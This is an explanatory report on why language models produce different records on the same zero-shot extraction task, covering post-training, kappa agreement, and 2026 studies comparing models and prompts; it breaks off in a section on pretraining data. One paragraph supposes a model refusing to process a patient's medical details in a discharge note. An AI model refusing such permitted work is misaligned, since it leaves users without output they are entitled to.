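# Why Language Models Disagree on the Same Zero-Shot Extraction Task, and What Prompts Can Fix

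## What is zero-shot extraction, and where can two models part ways?

Information extraction turns free text into structured data. For example, a hospital may want to turn hundreds of thousands of discharge summaries, the letters doctors write when a patient goes home, into a table with one row per patient and columns for details such as the reason for admission and the drugs prescribed. The columns and the values each may take make up the schema, and each filled-in row is a record. Older extraction systems had to learn from large collections of hand-labelled documents. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce the same table from written instructions alone.

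Those instructions form the prompt. Extraction is zero-shot if the prompt contains no worked examples of the task. *Large Language Model Prompting Techniques for Advancement in Clinical Medicine* (Shah, Xu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with one-shot prompting, which supplies one example, and few-shot prompting, which supplies several.

Examples can matter more than rules in an extraction prompt. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Augmented Instructions for Fine-grained Information Extraction*, divided a prompt into a task description, an extraction rule, an output format and examples, then removed the parts one at a time. Removing the examples lowered the June 2023 ChatGPT's F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and spurious items, from 54 to 30. Removing the extraction rule lowered it by about one point. Models have improved a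 great deal since, so the size of the first drop is probably out of date. But examples still show how to handle cases that the person writing the rules didn't anticipate. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, so how a model handles those cases depends on its training.

Two models given the same document and the same zero-shot prompt therefore often return different records. Much of the controlled research on why they differ studies annotation, a closely related task in which the model assigns one label to a whole text. Applying its findings to extraction requires some caution.

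### How training produces a model that can fill in a form

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a record grows one token at a time.

The model first acquires these probabilities in pretraining, where it adjusts billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of web pages, books and code, called the pretraining corpus. The result is a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of its behavior. Asked to continue a sentence beginning "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base produced the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and other stray web text. A base model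 may have the knowledge that a form requires and still be bad at filling one in. Base models also differ from the start, because each laboratory decides what text to keep. Lambert's *Lecture 1* puts a typical corpus at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more and adds that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much text as they use.

Post-training is all the training that follows. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the next-token objective but uses prompts paired with the desired answers, so the model learns to answer requests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far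 from the starting point. The reward applies to a whole answer, whereas SFT corrects one token at a time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model. Developers later added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where the reward comes from a test, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs.

People often use "RLHF" to mean all of this. Lambert writes that the term "has become synonymous with multiple overlapping approaches". This usage dates from early 2023, when ChatGPT's success made RLHF the best-known part of post-training. Much of the feedback now comes from other AI models, even though the H stands for "human". Someone who blames a model's guesswork on RLHF may be describing an effect of SFT, or of training on checkable tasks, since a finished commercial model has usually gone through several of these stages.

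These stages change a model's probabilities, and a small change can be enough to make two models disagree, even if no stage contains a rule about discharge summaries. Suppose two models have reached a field for smoking, and the next word can be either "no" or not_documented, the value for a field the text doesn't mention. One model gives "no" a probability of 0.55 and not_documented 0.45, while the other gives the reverse. The models are nearly identical on this point, but if the software always takes the likelier option, their records will disagree on every such note. Each token also becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so a choice in the first field can affect the fourth.

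### One note and two records

The note, the schema and both records in this example are invented.

> Man of 74, admitted with three days of fever and breathlessness. Chest X-ray showed pneumonia; he was also retaining fluid from known heart failure. Treated with antibiotics and intravenous furosemide. Daughter will stay with him for two weeks. Discharged on furosemide 80 mg daily, atorvastatin 20 mg at night and amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day.

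The prompt lists four fields with their permitted values and gives no further rules.

| Field | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for admission (free text) | pneumonia | worsening heart failure |
| Smoker (yes, no, not_documented) | not_documented | no |
| Needs help at home (yes, no, not_documented) | not_documented | yes |
| Discharge drugs (list) | a list of three entries: furosemide 80 mg daily; atorvastatin 20 mg at night; amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day | a single line of text: frusemide 80 mg once a day, amoxicillin 500 mg 3x/day, potassium chloride 600 mg daily |

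The records differ in every field, but some differences are more serious than others. "Frusemide 80 mg once a day" is the same fact as "furosemide 80 mg daily" in an older spelling. An exact-match scorer, which requires identical strings, counts this as a disagreement, while a semantic-match scorer, which compares meaning, does not. The choice of scorer can matter more than the choice of model. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, which compared four models extracting data from research on AI in brain imaging, accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 56.4% under exact match and from 80.5% to 83.4% under semantic match. *From API to Action*, which compared four models on clinical trials in Parkinson's disease, also attributes low agreement on its most complex fields to wording rather than poor accuracy.

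Model B also returned its drugs as one line where the schema asked for a list. A person would hardly notice the difference, but a program that expects a list may fail. To prevent this, the zero-shot prompt in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) tells the model not to deviate from a given structure in JSON, a common text format for data, and not to create new fields. The researchers arrived at that wording over several rounds of testing. Other format failures are more severe. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) counted outputs from which no structured record could be recovered, and found 31 in JSON, and 78 and 112 in two other data formats, XML and YAML. In all but three of these outputs, the model repeated the same text endlessly. Only one model, Phi-4, consistently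 avoided these failures.

The smoking field is different because the note doesn't mention smoking. For a set of 17 clinical fields, Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, requires an affirmative statement for "yes" and an explicit negation for "no", and uses not_documented when the note is silent. The distinction is meant to let later users of the data tell whether a doctor considered something and ruled it out or never wrote about it. By these definitions, Model B's "no" is wrong because the note never says that the patient doesn't smoke. But the example prompt didn't include the definitions, and many people filling in a form would put "no" for a habit that nobody mentioned.

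The two models disagree on the reason for admission even though neither misread the note. Pneumonia and heart failure are both in the text and both could explain the breathlessness, but it isn't clear from the note which one led to the admission. Because the field allows only one answer, two doctors might well disagree in the same way.

Model B inferred its "yes" for help at home from the daughter's visit. This is reasonable but possibly wrong, since she may simply be worried. Prompts rarely specify how far a model should go beyond the text, and models sometimes go a long way. One output in *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* contains an entry on respiratory distress with the remark "not explicitly stated but implied by" an oxygen reading of 100%. That remark shows that the entry is an inference, but a field that accepts only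 three values has no room for one, so an inferred "yes" looks the same as a documented one.

Two differences remain in the drug list. Model B left out atorvastatin and added potassium chloride, which doctors often prescribe with furosemide but which appears nowhere in the note. Omissions seem to be more common than wrong values. Of the 485 items that a system missed in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), 382 were absent from the output and 103 were present with the wrong value. Errors in that study correlated more strongly with the number of items to extract (0.45) than with the length of the transcript (0.24), so a short note with many items may be riskier than a long note with few. The study traced its largest losses from extra items to a few concepts that were plausible given the transcript but rarely used in the reference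 records. Some extra items of this sort reflect disagreement over what belongs in the record, but Model B invented the potassium chloride in the example.

The clinicians who checked *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a large dataset of extracted discharge summaries, sorted errors into fabrication, omission, incorrect attributes such as a wrong dose, and what they call clinically altered meaning. In this last type, the wording stays close to the source but the meaning changes, as it would if "possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia". These errors are hard to score because a matcher lenient enough to accept "frusemide" for "furosemide" can accept them too.

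If Model B had refused to process the patient's medical details, there would be no record to compare. An evaluator would have to decide whether to count the refusal as four disagreements or leave the note out, which would make the models look more alike than a user would find them. Broken records require the same decision. Murin excluded records that failed an automatic schema check, which is normal practice but means the agreement figures describe only the records that passed.

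### Kappa, or agreement beyond chance

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of notes on which two models give the same value. It misleads when one value dominates. If most notes contain nothing on a subject, two models that both return not_documented nearly every time will agree nearly every time, whatever they do with the notes that matter. Murin gives this as the reason for using Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement to be expected by chance:

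kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and negative values are worse than chance. Take 100 notes and one field, again invented:

| | Second model: no | Second model: not_documented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model: no | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| First model: not_documented | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

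The models agree on 20 + 60 notes, so observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each model kept its overall rates but assigned its answers to the notes at random. Both would answer "no" with probability 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 and not_documented with probability 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, for a total of 0.56. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.24 / 0.44, or about 0.55.

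Correcting for chance can lower the score sharply. Suppose instead that both models return not_documented on 80 notes, and each returns "no" on a different 10 of the remaining 20 and not_documented on the rest. Observed agreement is still 0.80, even though the models never agree on an explicit "no". Chance agreement is now 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11.

A single kappa does not show whether disagreements are consistent or scattered. In the table above, all 20 run in the same direction, with the first model readier to write "no", a pattern that one line in a prompt might correct. Kappa in this form also treats "yes" against "no" as no worse than "no" against not_documented. It is unstable when a value is very rare, so Murin left fields with fewer than ten "yes" answers out of the summary figures. Common verbal labels for kappa, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60,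 are based on the opinion of the people who proposed them.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each note, it takes the share of pairs of models that agree. If three of four models return "no" and the fourth returns not_documented, three of the six pairs agree, which gives 0.5. It averages this share over all notes and applies the same correction, but it calculates chance agreement from the rates of each value pooled across all the models, while Cohen's kappa uses each model's own rates. On the 100 notes above, the pooled rates are 0.30 and 0.70, so chance agreement is 0.58 and Fleiss' kappa is about 0.52, slightly lower than Cohen's.

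### Models, prompts, runs and the truth

A kappa of 0.55 means little unless the reader knows what the comparison held fixed. A researcher can measure the effect of the model by giving two models the same notes and prompt, and the effect of the prompt by rewording the instructions while keeping the model and notes the same. Murin did both, with three prompts that express one schema and two sizes of model from the same vendor, so each effect has its own figure. When two teams use different models and different prompts, comparing their results mixes the two effects.

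Repeated runs add a third source of variation. Temperature controls how the software picks the next token. At zero it always takes the most likely one, and at higher values it draws at random, with unlikely tokens coming up more often as the setting rises. The same model can then return two different records for the same note and prompt. *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, which tested answers to questions about HIV treatment rather than extraction, used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement among repeated runs of each model, separately from agreement between models. Kappa was as high as 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B and as low as 0.32 for the much smaller Mistral 7B. A model whose runs disagree this much will also disagree with any other model, and comparing a single run of each would make that noise look like a difference between the two. Murin set temperature to zero to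 rule this out. That removes the random draw but perhaps not all variation, since Lambert lists batch size and the way a server splits a model across chips as other things that can make results vary.

Accuracy is another separate measurement, and it needs a reference that people have checked. Murin had none, so the study can show that two records differ but not which is right. In the invented example, both models could have written "no" for smoking on this note and every similar one, agreeing perfectly while being wrong each time. Something similar happens with real documents. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, all four models gave the same answer on 910 items, but 129 of those answers did not match the experts' reference. The count uses exact match, so some of the 129 may differ only in wording.

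## How much do models differ on the same prompt, and how does that compare with changing the prompt?

In the most direct test on extraction, switching between two models while keeping the same prompt changed the extracted main reason for admission on nearly half of the hospital notes. Rewording the prompt for the larger model changed it on about one note in eight. In an annotation experiment with seven models, however, the layout of the task mattered more than the choice of model for one label and less for the other. Much of what extraction studies count as disagreement is the same fact in different words.

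### Models from four vendors on one prompt

*How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* compared Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google), Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), GPT 5.2 (OpenAI) and Sonar Pro (Perplexity). The same research group had collected the outputs on 2 February 2026 for an earlier benchmark, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026). They gave each model the text of 91 articles on AI in brain imaging, one at a time, and asked it to extract 22 fields from each.

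The zero-shot prompt defined every field, listed any permitted values, and instructed the models not to assume anything and to answer "not reported" when an article didn't give the information. One program converted all the PDFs to text beforehand, so differences in how well vendors' software reads PDFs couldn't affect the results. Each model produced 2,002 answers, which the researchers compared with an expert-compiled reference. They ran each model once at a temperature of 0.3, so some of the differences between models may be noise.

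| Model | Exact match | Semantic match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.4% | 82.3% |
| Sonar Pro | 52.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT 5.2 | 46.5% | 80.5% |

Under exact match, Gemini beat the other three models by more than chance would explain. Three reviewers then rescored the answers using rules they had written in advance, accepting abbreviations, synonyms, and differences in capitalization or minor wording. The gap between best and worst shrank from ten points to under three, and Claude moved from third place to first. Gemini probably led under exact match in part because its phrasing was closest to the reference's.

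All four models scored 0% under exact match on the field for an article's main performance result, yet Sulaimanov and colleagues found that each had recovered the right result in 89.0% to 97.8% of articles. Some answers used decimals where the reference used percentages. Others gave several figures instead of one, or added a remark about how the system was validated.

### How exact matching inflates disagreement

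The same problem affects comparisons between models. The researchers counted two answers as identical if they matched after a standard clean-up, such as expanding "DL" to "deep learning". Any other rewording counted as a disagreement. By this test, all four models gave different answers on 345 items. At least one answer matched the reference word for word on only 77 of those items, but at least one had the same meaning as the reference on 332. The other answers may still have been wrong, so this doesn't prove that the models agreed in substance, but it suggests that many of the 345 disagreements are less serious than a four-way split sounds.

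The semantic scores put a rough limit on how often the models can differ in meaning. Two models that both match the reference in meaning should also match each other, so they can differ only where at least one of them is wrong. Claude was wrong on 16.6% of items and GPT on 19.5%, so despite their similar accuracy they could differ on anywhere from about 3% to about 36% of items. They would differ on 36% if they never made a mistake on the same item, and on 3% if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible and took the same form.

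Semantic matching also makes mistakes. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) used a language model to judge each answer at three levels of strictness. Suppose the reference has "children" and a model returns "children aged 5–18 years". The answer adds detail, so it is wrong on the strict scale and right on the medium one. If the reference has the age range and the model omits it, the answer is right only on the lenient scale. Two people checked 100 of these judgements and agreed on 93%. Where they agreed, the judge matched them 85% of the time. With that much error in the scoring, a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

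Many real errors also remain even with lenient scoring. Tan and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 52 scientific papers. On the medium scale, the average F1 was about 65 for single fields, such as the sample size. It fell to about 42 when an answer had to link several fields correctly, such as each sample size to the right group of people. Accepting synonyms doesn't fix linking errors, because a record that pairs the wrong values is false even if the model found every value.

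### Which fields divide the models

In the brain-imaging study, the gaps on some fields were much larger than the average gap of ten points. All four models got the year of publication right at least 98.9% of the time. But exact-match accuracy on the risk of data leakage, meaning that test-set material may have reached the system in training, ranged from 26.4% for GPT to 81.3% for Gemini. Accuracy ranged from 29.7% for Claude to 85.7% for Gemini on the type of imaging, and from 4.4% for GPT to 57.1% for Gemini on sample size.

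Wording probably explains some of the gap on imaging type, since there are many ways to describe a scan. It is a poor explanation for the gap on leakage risk, where the prompt allowed only "low", "moderate", "high" and "unclear", so the models seem to have judged the same articles differently. GPT and Gemini differ by 50 articles on leakage risk but by only 36 items in total under semantic scoring. If semantic scoring didn't change the leakage results, GPT must have done better than Gemini on some other fields.

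The models also differed in how often they wrote "not reported" for something the article did report. Claude did so 26 times, Sonar Pro 80, Gemini 92 and GPT 101. Sulaimanov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because a model that nearly always supplies a value misses less but may get more wrong. They couldn't directly measure whether it does, since neither of the group's two studies checked systematically for invented values.

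The follow-up study grouped items by how the four answers split and checked the most common answer against the reference. It dropped eight items for which every model wrote "not reported".

| Split of the four answers | Items | Exact match | Semantic match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 910 | 85.8% | 95.3% |
| Three the same | 330 | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| Two the same, the others each different | 321 | 29.6% | 72.0% |

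The models split two against two on another 88 items, and the remaining 345 are the four-way splits. Accuracy falls steeply with agreement under exact matching. Under semantic matching, it drops clearly when the number of models that agree goes from four to three, but barely changes from three to two, so the steep fall in the exact-match column is partly due to the scoring.

The researchers also sorted the 22 fields by difficulty in advance. Easy fields, such as the study design, had a few fixed values. Medium fields, such as the country the data came from, required the model to find a piece of text. Hard fields required it to combine several parts of the article or make a judgement. The percentages here are exact-match accuracy, with the number of items in brackets.

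| Difficulty | All four the same | Three the same | Two the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96.6% (524) | 83.5% (85) | 72.7% (11) |
| Medium | 73.2% (365) | 56.8% (155) | 34.4% (131) |
| Hard | 38.1% (21) | 16.7% (90) | 23.5% (179) |

The models were unanimous on 524 of roughly 637 easy items but on only 21 of roughly 637 hard ones, and the 38.1% figure means that eight of those 21 answers were correct. The table also understates accuracy on the hard fields, because they include the main performance result, a field where no answer could pass an exact match.

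Fleiss' kappa among the four models, averaged over the fields, was 0.376. It fell to 0.304 when the researchers added the expert reference as a fifth rater, so the models agreed with each other more than with the experts. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.526 to 0.582 for pairs of models, and from 0.404 to 0.502 for each model against the reference. The researchers suspect that the models share some errors, but part of the drop in Fleiss' kappa comes from formatting. For the type of AI in each article, kappa was 0.864 among the models and dropped sharply with the experts included, because the reference labels were in a different format.

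### Changing the model and changing the wording

That study used a single prompt, so it can't show whether a different prompt would have changed the answers as much as a different model did. Murin varied both the model and the prompt on the same 1,500 discharge summaries, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano. One prompt described the task in continuous prose, another told the model to find and quote the relevant passages before answering, and a third set out each field as a separate question with options. All three prompts used the same schema, which included a main reason for admission chosen from 47 categories.

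| What changed | Notes on which the main reason for admission changed | Median kappa on the yes/no/not_documented fields |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with the same prompt | 45.7% to 47.8% | 0.32 to 0.43 |
| The prompt, with the larger model | 11.3% to 11.9% | 0.68 |
| The prompt, with the smaller model | 25.9% to 32.2% | 0.69 |

On both kinds of field, changing the model had more effect than changing the prompt. A new wording changed the main reason on one note in eight with the larger model, and on between a quarter and a third of notes with the smaller one. The smaller model's figures for the main reason come from a larger pool of 6,500 notes.

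Some of the disagreements between models may arise because one chooses a more specific category than the other. The smaller model put 44.1% of its admission tags in catch-all categories such as "other", compared with 26.4% for the larger model. If one model files a patient under "other" and the second names a blood disorder, their categories differ but don't really contradict each other. The study has no human reference, so it can't show how often the more specific choice was correct.

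The effect of wording also varied by field. With the smaller model, any two prompts agreed on how independent the patient was at discharge in more than 96% of notes, but agreement on whether the patient's condition had improved, stayed stable or worsened was between 69.7% and 84.1%. The model seems to have used "unchanged" as a default more often with some prompts than with others. The questionnaire prompt more often led the model to record a patient's mental status as intact when the evidence-first prompt led it to record that the note did not mention it.

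The study may understate the effect of wording. Before taking the main measurements, Murin ran an automatic procedure that rewrote the questionnaire prompt where its results differed from those of the other two prompts. This cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. Prompts written independently by three people would probably have produced results that differed more.

The study may also understate the effect of the model, because both of its models come from one vendor. In a pilot for an annotation project, *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that labels varied substantially more between vendors than within one. The researchers had also tried to vary the labels through the prompt, by asking models to imitate individual experts based on the experts' profiles and dissertations. That produced relatively little variation, so they used six models from six vendors instead.

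Murin's result shows that two models with nearly the same name can fill in a form very differently, but it doesn't establish that training data is the reason, because the models also differ in size. A smaller model has less capacity to store information from its training data and to follow a long list of instructions. It may also have had a different pretraining corpus or different post-training, and some vendors train small models on the outputs of large ones. Isolating the effect of training data would require comparing models that differ only in their data.

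### What merging "no" with not_documented removes

Most of the disagreement between prompts on the yes/no/not_documented fields was about how to record an absence. Murin showed this by relabelling both "no" and not_documented as "not yes" in the existing answers, then counting the disagreements again.

If a note never mentions palliative care, one prompt may yield "no" and another not_documented. The original count includes this disagreement, but the merge removes it by turning both answers into "not yes". The prompts still disagree after the merge if one yields "yes" and the other not_documented.

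Across the 6,500 notes, the number of disagreements fell by 68.6%, from 24,523 to 7,688. Most of the remaining disagreements were between "yes" and not_documented, which made up 29.4% of the original total. Only 1.9% of the original total were between "yes" and "no". The prompts therefore mostly changed how the model recorded that it had found nothing, and rarely led it to opposite claims about a patient.

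Merging categories can only reduce this simple measure of disagreement, so some fall was certain, but the size of the fall shows where the disagreements were. Chance-corrected agreement also improved. Between prompts, median kappa rose from 0.69 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.68 to 0.91 for the larger. Between models on the same prompt, it rose from between 0.32 and 0.43 to about 0.7. With the troublesome distinction removed, changing the model still made more difference than changing the prompt.

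The merge also explains why the larger model at first looked no more consistent than the smaller one. Before the merge, its kappa between prompts (where 100 is perfect agreement) was 42 points higher than the smaller model's for cognitive impairment but 40 points lower for acute kidney injury. It was lower for eight of the 17 fields, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. After the merge, the larger model's kappa was ten points higher for the typical field. The larger model seems to have been more consistent about whether a finding was present, but how it recorded an absence still depended on the prompt.

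Merging discards the distinction that the third value was meant to record. Murin also relabelled old answers instead of running a new prompt that asked only for "yes" or "not yes", and a model might answer that prompt differently. Merging does not help with a field such as the main reason for admission, where the model chooses among 47 positive answers.

### Splitting the variation into its sources

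Annotation studies can take this kind of comparison further because one label per text is easy to collect repeatedly. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and for hate speech. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4, three versions of Meta's Llama and two Mistral models.

The researchers kept the definitions and basic instructions constant and varied the arrangement of the task. Models labelled offensive language and hate speech in separate requests, or in the same request with either one first. They labelled one tweet or six at a time, and gave labels either alone or with a confidence score. This made 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 task designs. Each model ran each design three times at temperature 1, for about 756,000 labels of each kind. The prompts included a worked example, so the task was not strictly zero-shot.

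For each combination of model, design and run, the researchers calculated the share of tweets that received a given label. That produced 7 × 12 × 3 = 252 rates per label, which they modelled as a sum:

p(m,d,r) = μ + η(m) + δ(d) + ζ(m,d) + ε(m,d,r)

- p(m,d,r) is the rate that model m produced under design d in run r.
- μ is the overall average rate.
- η(m) is how far model m tends to sit above or below that average, whatever the design.
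- δ(d) is how far design d shifts the rate for models in general.
- ζ(m,d) is the extra shift when this particular model meets this particular design.
- ε(m,d,r) is what still changes when the same model repeats the same design.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average hate-speech rate is 30% and one model's rate is 11 points lower. Showing six tweets at a time adds 2 points for models in general and another 2 for this model, and random variation lowers this run by 0.3 points. The model's rate in this run is then 30 − 11 + 2 + 2 − 0.3 = 22.7%.

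The method treats each term after μ as a random draw from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates its variance. A design has both a general effect and an effect specific to the chosen model, so Reiter and colleagues add the variances of δ and ζ and call the sum task-design variance. They also include the sampling error from having only 3,000 tweets. The table gives the resulting standard deviations, in percentage points.

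| Source of variation | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Task design | 5.60 | 5.72 |
| Model | 3.25 | 6.93 |

Comparing the sources of variation requires variances, because standard deviations don't add up. For offensive language, task design accounts for about 74% of the total variance and the model for 25%. For hate speech, task design accounts for about 40% and the model for 59%. The models, tweets and designs are the same for both labels, so which source matters more depends on the label.

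Both effects are far larger than sampling error, which is the error researchers usually report. Sampling alone would give a 95% margin of about ±1.5 points for offensive language and ±1.7 for hate speech. Including all four sources of variance widens the margins to ±12.8 and ±17.7 points. The total variance is 76.7 times the sampling variance for offensive language and 110.6 times for hate speech.

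On the same tweets, the average hate-speech rate ranged from 18.6% for GPT-5.4, a recent model, to 39.8% for GPT-4o-mini, a much older and cheaper one. These two models had the widest gap in the experiment, yet both are from OpenAI, so the vendor's name is only a rough guide to how similar two models will be.

The ζ term was important. Showing six tweets at a time raised the hate-speech rate in three models and lowered it in four. It raised the rate by 11.0 points for the smallest Llama model and 8.8 for Mistral Large 3, but lowered it by 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. The average effect was an increase of 1.8 points, which doesn't describe any of these models well. The best layout for one model could therefore make results worse on another.

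A simple repeat test would miss some of this variation. When the researchers repeated the same design on the same model, the median Fleiss' kappa was 0.91. When they compared the majority label from three runs between designs on the same model, the median Cohen's kappa was 0.76. It was 0.54 when they compared the model's majority label with that of human annotators. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.93, 0.84 and 0.59 on the same three comparisons, so changing the design affected this strong model less, but still affected it. The smallest Llama model scored only 0.46 when the researchers repeated the same design, and including it widens the spread between models.

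Task design also affects human annotators. Across five versions of the task, the standard deviation in their rate was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech, compared with 4.6 and 5.1 for the models under the six designs that didn't ask for confidence. But asking for both labels together lowered the human rate of offensive language by about 6 points and raised the models' rate by about 2.7. Testing a design on people is therefore a poor way to predict how it will affect a model.

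These numbers don't apply directly to extraction, because judging whether a tweet is hateful is partly a matter of opinion, unlike extracting the dose of a drug. The sample also left out Claude and Gemini. But anyone who builds an extraction prompt makes similar choices, such as whether to ask for all the fields at once and whether to send several documents together. Murin's prompts did not vary these choices as much, and the tweet experiment did not vary wording, which may partly explain why the prompt looks less important in one study than in the other.

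### A case of near agreement

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, two of the models from the brain-imaging study, agreed much more closely on another task. *From Papers to Property Tables* (Rameshbabu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave both models the same prompt and the same 30 papers on how metals break apart under a sudden shock. The prompt asked for 37 fields per experiment, such as impact velocity and grain size. The models' values matched for 88.76% of fields.

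| Where the value came from | Share of fields on which the models matched |
|---|---|
| Text or tables | 89.26% |
| Calculation from other values | 85.54% |
| Figures | 47.75% |

The scoring method raised the agreement figure. The researchers converted units before comparing values and treated two numbers as equal if they differed by less than half a percent, which removes most of the spurious disagreement that exact matching creates. They also counted a field as a match if both models left it blank. They didn't correct for chance agreement, so the figure isn't comparable to a kappa.

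The prompt was also unusually thorough, and the researchers had revised it over several rounds. It defined symbols, fixed the units, supplied the physical formulas for derived values and told the model never to invent data. For each field, it preferred text and tables, then calculation, then figures. These detailed rules could explain the models' agreement, but the researchers didn't run a short prompt for comparison. Models may also simply agree more easily on numbers in tables than on the risk of data leakage.

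Rameshbabu and colleagues found three main causes of disagreement in the papers where the models differed most. Sometimes one model supplied a value that the other left out. In one paper, Gemini calculated a velocity from other quantities and Claude omitted it. Sometimes the models read a graph differently, as when Gemini took 0.45 gigapascals from a plot and Claude took 0.55. Sometimes a paper contained two defensible answers. One table listed a lower and an upper velocity for the point at which the metal starts to deform permanently. Gemini recorded the lower and Claude the upper, and the prompt had no rule for choosing between them.

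*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Scientific Information Extraction* (Schneider, Maitra and colleagues, 2026) tests extraction from a single machine-learning paper, using a prompt with a similar gap in its instructions. The prompt asked for the names and accuracies of the models in the paper. Claude 4.5 Sonnet listed all of them, while ChatGPT-5 gave only the best. One paper is not enough to generalize about either system, but the two tables would have had different numbers of entries even if every entry was correct.

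### Models released in late 2026

Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps. *ParseBench-2* (2026) tests a step before extraction, turning the image of a page into text and tables. It includes 12 recent commercial models that received the same prompt. Their scores ranged from 73.8 to 79.0 out of 100 on forms, but from 30.4 to 76.3 on charts. Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 77.8 and 77.6 on forms, but 74.1 and 38.6 on charts. This fits the result for figures in the metals papers, and it means that two models may disagree about a record because they read different numbers from the page.

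Models with close scores can succeed on different documents. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of systems on 100 long and deliberately difficult documents, each with a schema to fill in. Claude Opus 5.5 produced a perfect record for 61 documents, GPT-6 Astra for 59, and LlamaExtract, a specialised product, for 56. At least one of the three was perfect on 84 documents, compared with the 61 they would have covered if they had all succeeded on the same ones.

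Which of the two general models did better depended on the type of document. When the task was to add up values under a set of conditions, Astra was perfect on 8 of 12 documents and Opus on 4. On charts and maps, Opus was perfect on 20 of 25 and Astra on 16. Both did well on individual values, with an average F1 of 93.1 for Opus and 96.3 for Astra, but a single error makes a record imperfect, even if it has more than a thousand values.

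In this test, the two general models worked as agents that could write code, zoom in on pages and check their own results, rather than giving a single answer to a single prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran each system once per document, so chance may explain some of the difference in which documents each system extracted perfectly. They work for the company that sells LlamaExtract. They also built the documents to be hard for systems of this kind, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the systems handle ordinary paperwork.

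Their documents do show how one small difference in reading can produce many disagreements. One is a report of financial holdings followed by several amendments. According to a note on page 2, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces all the earlier tables. A system that overlooks this note and uses the original table gets 308 of 3,986 fields wrong. Comparing its output with that of a system that followed the note would show hundreds of disagreements, all caused by one sentence.

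## How do differences in pretraining data change what a model extracts?

Researchers have trained small models that differ only in their corpora and found that pretraining data changes what a model is good at. But they scored those models on multiple-choice questions and puzzles, not on extracting records from documents. Most of the evidence closer to extraction comes from finished models, which also differ in size and post-training.

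A corpus could affect a record in at least five ways. The examples in this table are invented and refer to the discharge note about the man with pneumonia.

| Route | Possible effect on the record | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar words and document types | A model that saw little clinical text doesn't recognise "frusemide" | Controlled experiments on multiple-choice tests; error analysis on extraction |
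| Default meaning of a field name | One model counts a daughter's visit as "help at home" and another doesn't | Error analysis on extraction; experiments on other structured output |
| Words that often occur together | The model adds potassium chloride because it so often appears with furosemide | Corpus counts, on stereotypes and fame |
| Remembered facts | The model replaces an unusual dose with the usual one | Controlled experiments on questions about a supplied text, which is close to extraction |
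| Memorised test documents | The model does well on a public test set because it has seen the answers | Question answering and tables |

### Training one model on several corpora

In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the corpus by training models from scratch with the same recipe on four collections of English text: C4, OpenWebText, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. The models had 400 million, 1.33 billion or 3.36 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, so they used it only for the smallest size.

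Their question was how far a model's score on a benchmark depends on whether its corpus uses the same words as the benchmark. They measured the match with word-level unigram cross-entropy (UCE):

UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

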